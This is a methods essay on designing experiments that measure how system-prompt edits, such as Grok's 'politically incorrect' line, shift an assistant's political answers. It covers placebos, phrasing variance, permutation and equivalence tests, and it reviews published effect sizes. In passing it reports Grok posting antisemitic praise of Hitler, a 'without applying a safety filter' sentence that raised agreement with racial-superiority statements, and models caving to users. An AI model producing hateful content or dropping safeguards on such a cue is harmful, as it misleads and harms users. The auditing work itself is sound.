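The experimenter should request a dated version of the model, because a general name can point to a newer version a month later. The experimenter should also store all answers, because providers withdraw old models. Timoneda, for example, can no longer put new questions to Grok 3 and can only reanalyse the conversations already collected.

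The judges score answers from all arms in mixed order, without being told which system prompt produced each one. Occasionally an answer will reveal its arm, for instance by mentioning that the assistant is allowed to be politically incorrect. The experimenter should count such answers and check whether the results hold without them.

Finally, the experimenter registers the analysis before the first run by publishing the questions, phrasings, weights, main comparison and treatment of missing answers. Missing answers need their own rule because an edit can change how many there are. In one comparison by Gupta and colleagues, 21% of replies hit the length limit in one arm and 38% in the other, and a reply that broke off before giving an answer counted as not giving in. Adjusting for this hardly changed the result, but it easily could have if the long replies had been the ones that gave in.

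### What each comparison identifies

The following invented figures show the share of political answers that take a side.

| Arm | Neutral thread | Charged thread |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 34% |
| Placebo | 33% | 37% |
| Line | 45% | 69% |
| Mirrored line | 43% | 45% |

Comparing the placebo with the original prompt gives the effect of adding any instruction, which here is three points in both contexts. Comparing the line with the placebo gives the effect of the line's content, which is 12 points in neutral threads and 32 in charged ones, or 22 on average. An operator who adds the line to the original prompt therefore gets an average shift of 25 points, but only 22 of them come from what the line says about political incorrectness.

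The difference between the 32 and the 12 points is the interaction between the line and the context. In this example, a study with only neutral threads would have missed most of the effect. In neutral threads, the mirrored line raises engagement by 10 points over the placebo, nearly as much as the line does, so most of the line's effect there comes from inviting claims of any kind. The mirrored line adds only 8 points in charged threads, so the word "incorrect" makes a large difference there.

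These gaps have to be compared with the variation between identical requests. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), the yes-or-no choice varied across three identical calls in 20 of 320 combinations of model and statement (6.25%).

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, proposes that a prompt's content should count as mattering only if the prompt beats first an unaided baseline and then a placebo of the same form. İşcan applied this rule to small models that had failed programming tasks and were given information about their errors. The models passed the public tests in 10 of 40 hard cases with the real information and in 12 with a placebo that kept its form but not its content. Without the placebo, the ten successes might have looked like evidence that the information helped. For political edits, both comparisons should be tested for a difference in either direction, because there is no correct answer.

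### When several lines change together

xAI used ablations, among other experiments, to find the three lines it blamed for the July posts. Removing one line at a time can be misleading, however. Suppose that Grok praises Hitler only if the prompt tells it both to mirror the thread and not to worry about offending people. Removing either line stops the behaviour, so each looks like the sole cause. If instead either line is sufficient by itself, removing just one changes nothing and both look harmless.

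A factorial design tests every combination of the lines being studied. Three lines, each present or absent, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts, with a placebo of equal length replacing each absent line. The main effect of a line is the mean score of the four prompts that contain it minus the mean score of the four that do not. An interaction is the difference between the lines' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which tests 27 combinations of three kinds of instruction, calculates it by subtracting the baseline score and each instruction's separate effect from the actual score.

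For example, suppose 1% of answers are hateful at baseline, 2% with either of two lines and 12% with both. Each line alone adds one point, so if the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 3%. The actual rate is nine points higher, and this difference is the interaction. The main effect of each line is 5.5 points, the average of the one point it adds alone and the ten it adds when the other line is present. Because that average is far from both effects, a report should give the results for all four prompts.

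The number of prompts doubles with every line tested, so the two new lines of July 6 and the three that xAI blamed would take 32. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to how small language models are built, and ran a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 combinations. A fractional design like this leads to aliasing, which means that some effects can't be told apart. In the usual half-sized design for five factors, the interaction between any two lines can't be separated from the interaction among the other three. Running half the combinations makes sense when each one requires training a new model. But a system prompt takes almost no effort to change, and the July posts may well have depended on three lines acting together, so running all 32 prompts seems the better choice.

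In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (November 2026), Huang and Lee had three models use six facts about each of 340 General Social Survey respondents to predict how that person had answered two questions about vaccines. A formal prompt in the style of a survey record tended to give better predictions than a casual one, but it also listed the facts as labelled fields instead of putting them in sentences. To separate the effects of wording and layout, Huang and Lee tested all four combinations of casual or formal wording with sentences or a list, running each prompt three times per respondent and question.

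Weighted kappa measures the match between predicted and real answers, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On confidence in the federal government's oversight of vaccine safety, the benefit of the "formal" prompt came mainly from its list layout. The complete rewrite raised kappa by 0.125 for GPT-5.4-mini, of which the list contributed 0.102 and the formal wording 0.023. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the list raised kappa by 0.063 and the formal wording lowered it by 0.014.

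The two components also interacted. The next table covers Claude's predictions of answers on whether vaccines are safe. It shows how each prompt changed the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers, compared with the casual prompt in sentences. Negative figures are improvements.

| Layout | Casual wording | Formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0 | −0.250 |
| List | −0.194 | −0.253 |

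The two changes together reduced the distance by 0.253, hardly more than the formal wording alone. If their effects had added up, the reduction would have been 0.444. On federal oversight, for the same model, the list reduced the distance by 0.090 but the formal wording increased it by 0.137, so the complete rewrite made the distribution slightly worse.

Each component still combines more than one change, because the new layout also altered how the prompt gave a person's income, and the new wording also switched from the second to the third person. Huang and Lee ran this part after they knew the main results, and they put everything in the user's message, with no system prompt. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about Grok, but the same calculation would apply to its instructions.

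### Common faults

Measured against this design, studies of prompts often have one or more of five faults:

- Each arm has only one phrasing. Kröger and Barkett compared Grok 4's published prompt with a single handwritten version that favoured a conservative Christian worldview, so their result could be specific to that version. Huang and Lee wrote two more formal prompts to check for this. Agreement rose in 17 of 18 comparisons across the three wordings, but the effect on the distribution differed significantly from that of the original wording in 6 of 12.
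- There is no placebo. Accounts of the New York Times replay mention no irrelevant edit, so one cannot tell how many of the 41 answers would have moved after any change to the prompt.
- The arms run on different days. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces several updates that xAI made to the prompt of "Ask Grok" within one week. Comparing screenshots from a Monday and a Friday could therefore span more than one edit.
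- Several changes count as one. SycEval, a test of whether models give in to users, found that they do so more often when the objection comes before their answer than after it. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the early objections always named an alternative answer, while the milder late ones did not. They added the missing arm, a late objection that names an answer. Naming alone raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 49 points, and with naming held equal, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.
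- A bare model stands in for the product.

The last fault is the hardest for outside researchers to correct. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to the APIs and chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They switched off memory, opened a new chat for every question and submitted each question to both within seconds. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For five models they also added publicly circulating system prompts, but the typical accuracy gap hardly changed (6.4 points with the prompts, 6.5 without). These prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not verify that both routes led to the same model.

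The gap between a model's API and web scores can widen sharply within months. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how readily models validate pseudo-science. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In February 2026, the API score was 75.0, but 13 of 15 runs on the web scored 0. A researcher who tested only the API would have missed the change.

A published prompt may not be the one in use, as Willison found for Grok in July 2025. Outsiders can imitate the product more closely by adding search results and scripted threads to their requests, but they should report the result as the effect of the edit on that setup. Only the operator can run the four arms in the deployed assistant, with the real prompt, search and filters. Operators could do this on stored threads before an edit goes live, without publishing the answers.

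## Separating a wording effect from noise

Suppose an experimenter runs one version of the "politically incorrect" line 1,000 times and one placebo line 1,000 times, and the answers under the first are five points further right on a scale from 0 to 100. With so many runs, chance can hardly explain the gap. But the experimenter still doesn't know whether the answers moved because of the permission to be politically incorrect or because of how this particular sentence was worded. Perhaps the words "well substantiated" led the model to cite think tanks, and "backed by evidence" would have had no effect. More runs of the same sentence cannot settle this, because they all contain the same words.

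### The fixed-effect fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Suppose researchers want to know whether people read verbs more slowly than nouns, and they give 20 verbs and 20 nouns to 500 readers. The result will be very precise for these 40 words. But if the chosen verbs happen to be rarer than the chosen nouns, readers will be slower on them even if verbs in general are no harder to read. Testing more readers wouldn't fix this, because they would read the same 40 words.

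In statistics, a factor is fixed if the conclusion is only about the items in the study, and random if those items stand for a larger set. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes the fallacy of treating particular words or sentences as fixed and then drawing a conclusion about language in general. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates both the average effect and the variation between items.

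The mistake can have large consequences. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that the usual tests could, in extreme cases, report one at least ten times as often as they should, which at the customary 5% level means in at least half of all experiments. In brain-scanning research, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports that over 60 of 100 surveyed articles clearly needed to treat their pictures or words as a sample, and that doing so often halved the size of the measured effects.

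Testing more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, and the pattern was similar across models. But all the models received the same translated phrases, so, as Amayuelas and colleagues concede, comparing models cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of their wording in it. A second, independent translation would have done more to separate these effects than adding another model.

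Whether to treat a phrasing as fixed or random depends on the claim. An operator about to deploy one exact sentence can treat it as fixed, because no other phrasing will reach users. The prompts in the New York Times replay can also be treated as fixed when the claim is only that Grok answered differently under the July 11 text than under the May 16 text, since xAI actually used both. Showing that instructions to distrust the media move answers to the right would require testing paraphrases of those instructions.

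### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a method for estimating how much a score would change under other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in 1963, mainly for tests and examinations. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply it to scores from language models.

The researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish, such as good and bad essays, and which conditions should not affect them, such as the choice of examiner. Each kind of condition is a facet. A generalizability study (G-study) then varies all the facets together and estimates a variance component for each facet and interaction. A decision study (D-study) uses these components to predict how precise other designs would be, such as one with more examiners and fewer essays.

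Kishore's example uses simulated scores for 120 requests written by learners of English. Three models scored each request five times with each of four versions of the same scoring instruction. Repeated runs of one model with one version agreed closely, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.94 (the maximum is 1). But the score from a single run had a reliability of only 0.74 for predicting how other models and versions would rank the requests.

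Running the same combination five times raised this figure to only 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two versions raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the sizes of these components, so the simulation does not measure how large they are in practice, but it shows why agreement between runs is weak evidence. If a model misreads an instruction the same way every time, its scores will be highly consistent.

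The size of the phrasing component also depends on the outcome measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each prompt 100 times per model. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas a model produced. Several of the prompts deliberately encouraged originality, so the 36% partly reflects steerability. Even so, a phrasing component estimated for engagement may not apply to stance.

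Phrasing may matter a great deal for political texts. Amayuelas and colleagues asked models for neutral texts and found that 88% of the variance was between texts that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. The share did not change when they switched off random sampling, so they attribute it to how the prompts were phrased. This is probably too high an estimate for true paraphrases, because the requests also differed in genre and in the aspect of the topic. A news article about one side of climate policy is a different task from an essay about another. The measure was also fairly noisy for individual texts. The finding is still a good reason not to judge a model's position from a single request.

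### The error of a difference between arms

For a system prompt experiment, the quantity of interest is the difference between two arms, such as the line and its placebo. Suppose each arm has V phrasings, and the experimenter puts the same N questions to every phrasing, with R runs each. The variance of the measured difference is then:

variance = 2σ²(phrasing)/V + σ²(question-specific effect)/N + 2σ²(run)/(VNR)

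Each σ is a standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, and its square, σ², is a variance component. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one.

The phrasing term covers differences between sentences that are meant to say the same thing. It has a factor of 2 because each arm has its own sentences, and only increasing V reduces it. The question-specific effect is how much more or less an edit moves answers to one question than it does on average. It has no factor of 2 because it is already a difference between arms. It doesn't matter whether a question usually gets left-wing or right-wing answers, because both arms receive the same questions. The last term covers ordinary variation between runs, and any additional run reduces it.

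In an invented example, a judge scores each answer's slant from 0 (left) to 100 (right), and the line moves the average five points to the right. The standard deviations are 4 points for phrasing, 10 for the question-specific effect and 20 for runs.

With one phrasing per arm, 40 questions and 25 runs of each question, each arm has 1,000 runs. A naive analysis treats these as independent observations and includes only the last term, 2 × 400/1,000 = 0.8, which gives a standard error of √0.8, or 0.89 points. The observed shift is more than five times as large, so it looks beyond doubt under this analysis.

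The full variance is 35.3, of which phrasing contributes 32, questions 2.5 and runs 0.8. This gives a standard error of 5.94, which is larger than the shift. Even an infinite number of runs would reduce it only to 5.87.

| Phrasings | Questions | Runs of each combination | Runs per arm | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 5.94 |
| 8 | 40 | 3 | 960 | 2.71 |
| 24 | 40 | 1 | 960 | 2.16 |
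| 24 | 80 | 1 | 1,920 | 1.73 |

The naive figure is correct only for these two prompts and 40 questions, where the 95% interval for the true shift is 3.2 to 6.8 points. For the broader claim that this kind of instruction moves political answers to the right, the interval is −6.6 to 16.6 points, so the experiment is nearly uninformative. With only one phrasing per arm, the experiment also can't measure how much results vary between phrasings. The 4-point figure for that variation would have to come from another study.

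Using eight phrasings with three runs each takes slightly fewer runs in total and cuts the standard error by more than half, to 2.71. The interval is now −0.3 to 10.3 points. A rightward shift is likely, and a large leftward one is practically ruled out, but the result just misses significance at the usual 5% level. With a standard error of 1.73, as in the last row, a true shift of five points would be significant at that level in about four out of five experiments.

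The analysis should account for differences between questions as carefully as differences between phrasings. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* simulates experiments in which an effect differs between clusters, such as the many answers to one question. When the analysis ignored this variation, tests at the 5% level found nonexistent effects in about 20% to 50% of cases. An experimenter who only wants to make a claim about the 40 questions in the study can leave this variation out of the model, but few people would want to read such a narrow claim.

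A pilot can provide estimates of the variance components. In the design with eight phrasings, suppose the phrasing averages within an arm have a variance of 19.3. Each average is based on 120 runs, so run variation contributes 400/120, or 3.3, and the remaining 16 is due to phrasing. This estimate is rough because there are so few phrasings. In Kishore's example with four phrasings, the prompt component was estimated at 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten checked paraphrases.

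The formula is also simplified. Some phrasings may affect some questions more than others, which would add a term that shrinks as V × N grows. But if each phrasing has a placebo with the same grammar, the two may share part of their phrasing effect. Any shared part cancels in the difference, so the formula overstates the error.

### A test that flips signs

Helm and Priebe show how badly standard tests can perform when they ignore phrasing. They had each of ten models play 100 shoppers and asked each shopper how interested they were in a product that a customer had described. They mainly compared sneakers with boots, using many paraphrases of each description. To check the tests, they split 50 descriptions of sneakers in half and compared the halves. Both halves described the same product, so any significant difference in interest was a false alarm.

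In some settings, standard paired tests at a nominal 5% level gave false positives more than 80% of the time. One of them, the sign test, counts how many shoppers prefer each product and treats their preferences as independent. But all the shoppers read the same descriptions. If "trainers" appeals slightly less than "sneakers" to most of them, they will lean the same way because of the wording rather than the product. Adding shoppers then makes the error worse, as adding runs does in the invented example.

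Their alternative is a permutation test that treats each pair of phrasings as one observation:

1. For each pair, subtract the average score under one version from the average score under the other.
2. Average these differences to get the observed shift.
3. Give each difference a random plus or minus sign and take the average again. If the two versions have the same effect, either sign was equally likely from the start.
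4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of averages at least as far from zero as the observed shift.

Suppose the eight pairs in the earlier example give differences of 14, 10, 9, 6, 5, 3, −3 and −4 points, which average 5. Eight signs have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, and 18 of these produce an average of at least 5 or at most −5. The p-value is therefore 18/256, or about 0.07, so the shift is again suggestive but not significant.

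The number of pairs limits how strong the evidence can be. If all M differences point the same way, only two of the 2^M possible sign patterns are that extreme, the observed one and its opposite, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^M. That is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. Significance at the 5% level therefore requires at least six pairs, and with exactly six, all the differences must point the same way.

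With five or fewer pairs, an exact two-sided test has no chance of detecting a real difference, however many shoppers take part. Helm and Priebe overlook this limit in their consistency theorem, which states that the chance of detection approaches 100% as the number of shoppers grows, for any fixed number of phrasings. They report detection rates of up to 67% with five pairs, possibly because their algorithm draws sign patterns at random, so the estimated p-value can fall below 0.05 by chance. With so few pairs, it is easy to go through every pattern instead.

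Their mathematical model also differs from their check on real data. As printed, the model gives both products in a pair the same phrasing effect, which would cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. In the real data, the two halves of the sneaker descriptions used different sentences, so their phrasing effects did not cancel. Experiments on system prompts resemble the sneaker check, since a political line and its placebo necessarily use different words. The high false alarm rate is therefore relevant to them, even though the printed model doesn't fully explain it.

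Their advice on budgets agrees with the variance formula. For one model, Ministral 14B, 20 phrasings with five runs each detected the difference between sneakers and boots every time, while five phrasings with 20 runs each detected it only 49% of the time. Both designs used 50 shoppers and the same number of requests.

In an experiment on system prompts, the test covers only the variation between phrasings. Every pair uses the same 40 questions, so if the line happens to have an unusually strong effect on many of them, all eight differences will be too large. The experimenter can repeat the test with one difference per question, averaged over phrasings, but this version ignores the variation between phrasings. A mixed-effects model accounts for variation between phrasings and between questions at the same time.

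### Errors from the judge

The variance formula leaves out the variation the judge adds. Messing included it when applying the total evaluation error framework to several data sets. The naive standard errors in that paper reflect only the spread between scored items, under one judge with one instruction. In the applications to safety and political ideology, they were 53% to 70% too small, so the real standard errors were about two to three times as large. An April 2026 version of the paper gave 43% and 41%, so the exact percentages should be treated as approximate.

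In the safety data, judge models classified answers from several assistants as safe or unsafe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular answers for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, and the variation in its effect from judge to judge accounted for another 12.4%.

These figures don't measure the influence of system prompts. Messing varied the instructions given to the judges after the assistants had written their answers, and the assistants' own instructions stayed the same. The 0.5% is therefore not evidence that small edits to Grok's prompt hardly matter.

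The wording of a judge's instructions can also matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent instructions on ten questions, with 20 repetitions each. The preferred answer differed between the instructions on two questions for one judge and on three for the other. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words with synonyms changed the result by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance, but one version with rearranged clauses differed from the other phrasings by 8 to 28 points. Messing's safety data contained mostly clear cases, which may be why wording mattered so little there.

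More data can make a naive interval less reliable. Messing used judges to score pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. With 100 pairs, the naive 95% interval had reasonable coverage. With 2,000 pairs, it contained the correct value only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed it around the result of one judge with one instruction.

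Comparing prompt versions cancels a judge's constant error, but not an error that depends on something the edit changes, such as answer length. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated model scores, and neither the generalizability analysis nor high agreement with human raters revealed it. If a line in a system prompt makes answers longer and all the judges score longer answers as more slanted, every phrasing will show the same false shift. The experimenter can check for this by comparing answers of similar length or by having people score some of the answers.

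### Many comparisons

If researchers test each of 40 questions separately at the 5% significance level, an edit that has no effect will still produce two false positives on average. The chance of at least one is 87% if the tests are independent. A report that "the edit changed Grok's answers on immigration and gun control" could easily be based on two false positives.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/40 = 0.00125. It makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real shifts. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported shifts. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.00125, the second smallest with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on, then reports every shift up to the last one that meets its threshold. If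 the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02, and no larger one meets its threshold, the researcher reports one shift under Bonferroni and three under Benjamini-Hochberg.

Neither correction fixes a wrong standard error. In the invented example, the naive analysis of one phrasing gives a p-value of about 2 in 100 million, which would still be significant after almost any correction.

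Reports may leave out some of the comparisons that were run. Suppose a critic tests ten versions of a politically irrelevant line and publishes only the one with the largest rightward shift. If the standard deviation between phrasings is 4 points, the published shift will on average be about six points further right than that of a typical phrasing. An operator can instead publish the phrasing that moved the answers least.

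Messing calculated the same kind of advantage for developers who submit many variants of a model to Chatbot Arena and report only the best. With 27 variants, the number Meta reportedly tested before releasing Llama 4, a developer could expect to gain 56 points on the site's rating scale under a single judge with one instruction. Averaging over three judges and five instructions reduced this to 32. Averaging also helps against selective reporting of system prompts, since the mean of eight phrasings varies much less than any one of them. It works best if the experimenter registers all the phrasings in advance and reports each result.

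### When no significant shift means no shift

A small enough test can show no significant shift for any edit, so an operator accused of tilting its assistant can't rebut the charge with that result alone. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that failing to find a difference is not evidence that two models are equivalent. The paper concerns compressed models, but the reasoning also applies to two versions of a prompt. The design with one phrasing had a standard error of 5.94, so a test with that design would usually show no significant shift even if the true shift were ten points.

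To show that an edit causes no meaningful shift, the experimenter fixes the largest tolerable shift (the margin) in advance, as when blind raters check whether two prompts are equivalent. The standard method is to run two one-sided tests, one for a shift to the right as large as the margin and one for an equally large shift to the left. The edit passes only if the data rule out both shifts. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift to lie within the margin, the rule that *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) uses for exam questions.

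Suppose another edit moves slant by one point, and the operator has declared a margin of five points either way. With eight phrasings and a standard error of 2.71, the 90% interval runs from −3.5 to 5.5 points. The interval contains zero, so the shift is not significant. But it also extends beyond five, so the operator has not shown that the edit is harmless and should report that the result is inconclusive.

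With the naive standard error of 0.89, the interval would be −0.5 to 2.5, and the edit would pass easily. A naive analysis thus produces false alarms when someone looks for a shift and false reassurance when someone tries to rule one out. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a study of models that convert written rules into workflows, acknowledges this weakness. It certified one system as equivalent to a stronger model within five points, but it ran each system only once, and its intervals leave out variation between runs and between paraphrases.

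The choice of margin needs a reason. *Orchestrating LLM Agents* used a fifth of a standard deviation because a tenth would have required impractically large samples and a looser limit might have passed items that differed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) based its margin on the subject matter, choosing five percentage points because the two groups of models it had identified were 30 to 48 points apart. The second approach suits political answers better, since readers care about the size of a shift rather than how many samples were practical to collect. An operator could, for instance, set the margin at a small fraction of the shift that an openly partisan instruction produces in the same assistant.

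No single margin suits every outcome. Five percentage points may be reasonable for the share of answers that take a side, but it is too wide for the share that are antisemitic, because an edit that raised that share from almost nothing to 1% would fall within the margin.

Readers who distrust the operator's margin can ask for the tightest margin that the data support, which is 5.5 points in the example. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin for its own data, partly because its more than 11,000 pairs of trials were enough to make even a trivial effect statistically significant. Reporting this margin lets readers see when a statistically significant shift is too small to matter.

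Showing that an edit causes no shift usually takes more data than finding a large one. If an edit has no effect, even the design with 24 phrasings and 80 questions would pass a five-point margin slightly under 80% of the time. A design with one phrasing could never pass, because its 90% interval is almost 20 points wide whatever the result.

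## How large the measured shifts are

In large models, naming an ideology moves political answers further than rephrasing an instruction does. The difference ranges from about twofold to more than tenfold, depending on the ideology and the model. The clearest evidence comes from *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, which measured both changes on one scale. Seven openly available models answered the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes." The test gives an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). In the three largest models, reordering the answer options moved the average scores by 0.05 to 0.25 points, and rephrasing the instruction moved them by 0.11 to 0.62. Adding the label "right-authoritarian" moved them by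 4.67 to 7.18, and adding "left-libertarian" moved them by 0.90 to 2.35.

All three changes were user-side, meaning they altered the user's message. System-side changes, which alter the operator's instructions, may have larger or smaller effects. Most of the evidence on political wording below also comes from user-side changes.

### Formatting, paraphrase and language

For the tests of format and phrasing, each model answered as 20,000 invented people. The order of the options hardly changed the answers of the three models with 70 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models with seven or eight billion parameters shifted more, and Mistral 7B moved by 1.27 points on the social axis.

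Being larger protected models less against rephrased instructions than against reordered answer options. Llama 3.1 70B, the steadiest model when the options were reordered, moved by about half a point when the instruction was rephrased, and Mistral 7B moved by 1.51 points on the social axis. *Political Ideology Shifts* credits Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) with the earlier finding that models' answers to survey questions can depend on the wording.

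Half a point is a small shift on this test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) worked out the test's unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Only 18 statements count towards the economic score, and changing the answer to one of them from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" moves the score by 1.11 points on average. The same change to one of the 43 social statements moves the social score by 0.47 points on average. The largest effect of rephrasing in the big models, 0.62 points on the social axis, is therefore about the same as changing one social answer from one extreme to the other. More individual answers may have changed, since movements in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

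Even these figures probably overstate the effect of a true paraphrase. One version of the instruction asked for the model's opinion from the persona's perspective. Another asked which position the persona would most likely take, and a third opened with "You are" followed by the persona's description. Predicting what a coach would answer is a different task from answering as the coach, so blind raters might not judge these versions equivalent.

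Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families under 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format, option order and other features. Language was one of the most influential features, often moving the scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. French and German could shift them about as much as Slovenian and Persian, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to languages with little training text. Storing the models' parameters at lower precision made the least difference.

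A sentence added to some of the user messages, which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect. When the models wrote a free answer before choosing an option, this sentence moved their social scores towards the authoritarian end by 0.59 to 3.12 points across all 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

Of the prompts in these studies, this note is the closest to xAI's permission to be politically incorrect, because it lifts a restriction without naming a position. Agreement with a statement of racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on the four-step answer scale. But agreement that astrology explains many things rose by 1.20 steps, so the note apparently made the models agree with whatever statement they were reading. The note also had only one wording, and it included an outright request to accept the premise, which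 xAI's line did not.

### Existing and new policies

In another user-side test, a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) takes this example from a study by Wynes, Shah and Milardović at the University of Waterloo.

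*AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (University of Waterloo, 2026) describes a study in which six chatbots gave 28,800 answers to 24 scenarios. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and described each plan once as new and once as existing. The chatbots favoured going ahead 70% of the time when the plan was already in place and 34% when it was new. The choice of chatbot explained only 6.2% of the variation.

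ScholarPeer also gives an odds ratio of 7.5, which makes the shift look larger. The two percentages alone produce an odds ratio of about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.34/0.66). The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the scenarios. The gap of 36 percentage points is easier to compare with other studies.

This may not be a wording effect, because the two questions also differ in whether the policy already exists. Repealing a policy can have drawbacks that declining to adopt it does not, so a consistent adviser could answer the two questions differently, as in the poll on "amnesty" and a "path to citizenship". Still, a gap of 36 points seems large for that reason alone, particularly as the example scenarios include no information about the drawbacks of repeal.

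The form of the question may also contribute. In the turbine example, the chatbot in effect answers "no" both times, advising against introducing the pause and against repealing it. If all the questions took this form, a general preference for "no" would look like a preference for existing policy. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes such a yes–no bias in models' answers to moral dilemmas and reports that human respondents do not share it. A test could separate the two explanations by asking whether to keep the policy for half of the existing policies, and whether to repeal it for the other half.

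### Charged words and cues about the user

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran the most thorough user-side comparison of loaded terms. They tested ten models, including fairly recent ones such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One pair of questions was about military aid, either to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation". They used five such pairs for each of 23 combinations of topic and country, and ran every question five times.

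On a stance scale from 1 to 5, answers to the two versions of a question differed by 0.74 points on average, always shifting toward the side whose vocabulary the question used. The gap was largest on Gaza (1.10) and gun control (1.01) and smallest on immigration (0.28), where one version used the phrase "illegal immigrants".

Models also answered in two formats, multiple choice and free text of up to 50 words. For the seven openly available models, the effect of terminology ranged from 0.51 to 1.55 points in multiple choice and from 0.27 to 0.92 in free text. For the three commercial models, it ranged from 0.16 to 1.01 in multiple choice and from 0.25 to 0.36 in free text. The effect was smaller in free text for most models, but it was present in all of them.

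Building an assumption into the question moved the answers further, by 1.14 points on average. Here free text increased the effect in eight of the ten models. This increase is less alarming than it sounds, because the measure can't distinguish a model that was persuaded from one that was only being helpful. For example, one of the free-text questions reads "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" If a model answers by explaining how, a judge who reads only the stance of the explanation will score it as opposed to immigration. An ideal assistant would point out that the assumption is disputed.

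Information about the user also shifted the answers. Before each question, an invented user gave their race, gender, age, education and political ideology. Answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the openly available models, by 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna. The other four characteristics made little difference, which suggests that the models react much more to a stated political preference than to demographic stereotypes.

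The researchers left two models out of this result, one for lack of computing power and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts, with fewer for conservative users than for liberal ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9% of the time. The gap between liberals and conservatives remained when the researchers compared only questions that a model had answered for both.

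Törnberg and Schimmel's test with Democratic and Republican questioners had a similar result. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues report that the audit scores shifted with the asker's stated identity. A model may also infer a questioner's identity from the questions, so this matters for every audit, including one of system prompts. If both versions of the test contain the same cues, the inference alone cannot create a difference between them, but editing the prompt could change how strongly the model responds to those cues.

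### Personas and named ideologies

A persona can shift answers without any added political label. In the main experiment of *Political Ideology Shifts*, the models took on 200,000 personas. In the three largest models, the typical persona's scores lay about 1.3 to 1.4 points from the average of all personas, clearly more than the effect of rephrasing. Personas connected with history tended to lean left on economics, and those with business to lean right. A few statements, such as those on treating land and drinking water as commodities, accounted for much of the difference. Some persona descriptions contained political cues, so the spread doesn't come only from stereotypes about jobs and hobbies.

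Adding the words "right-authoritarian" to the personas moved the three largest models 4.67 to 5.55 points to the right and 6.87 to 7.18 points towards the authoritarian end. Adding "left-libertarian" moved them only 0.90 to 1.77 points to the left and 1.89 to 2.35 points towards the libertarian end, probably mostly because the models already leaned left and libertarian.

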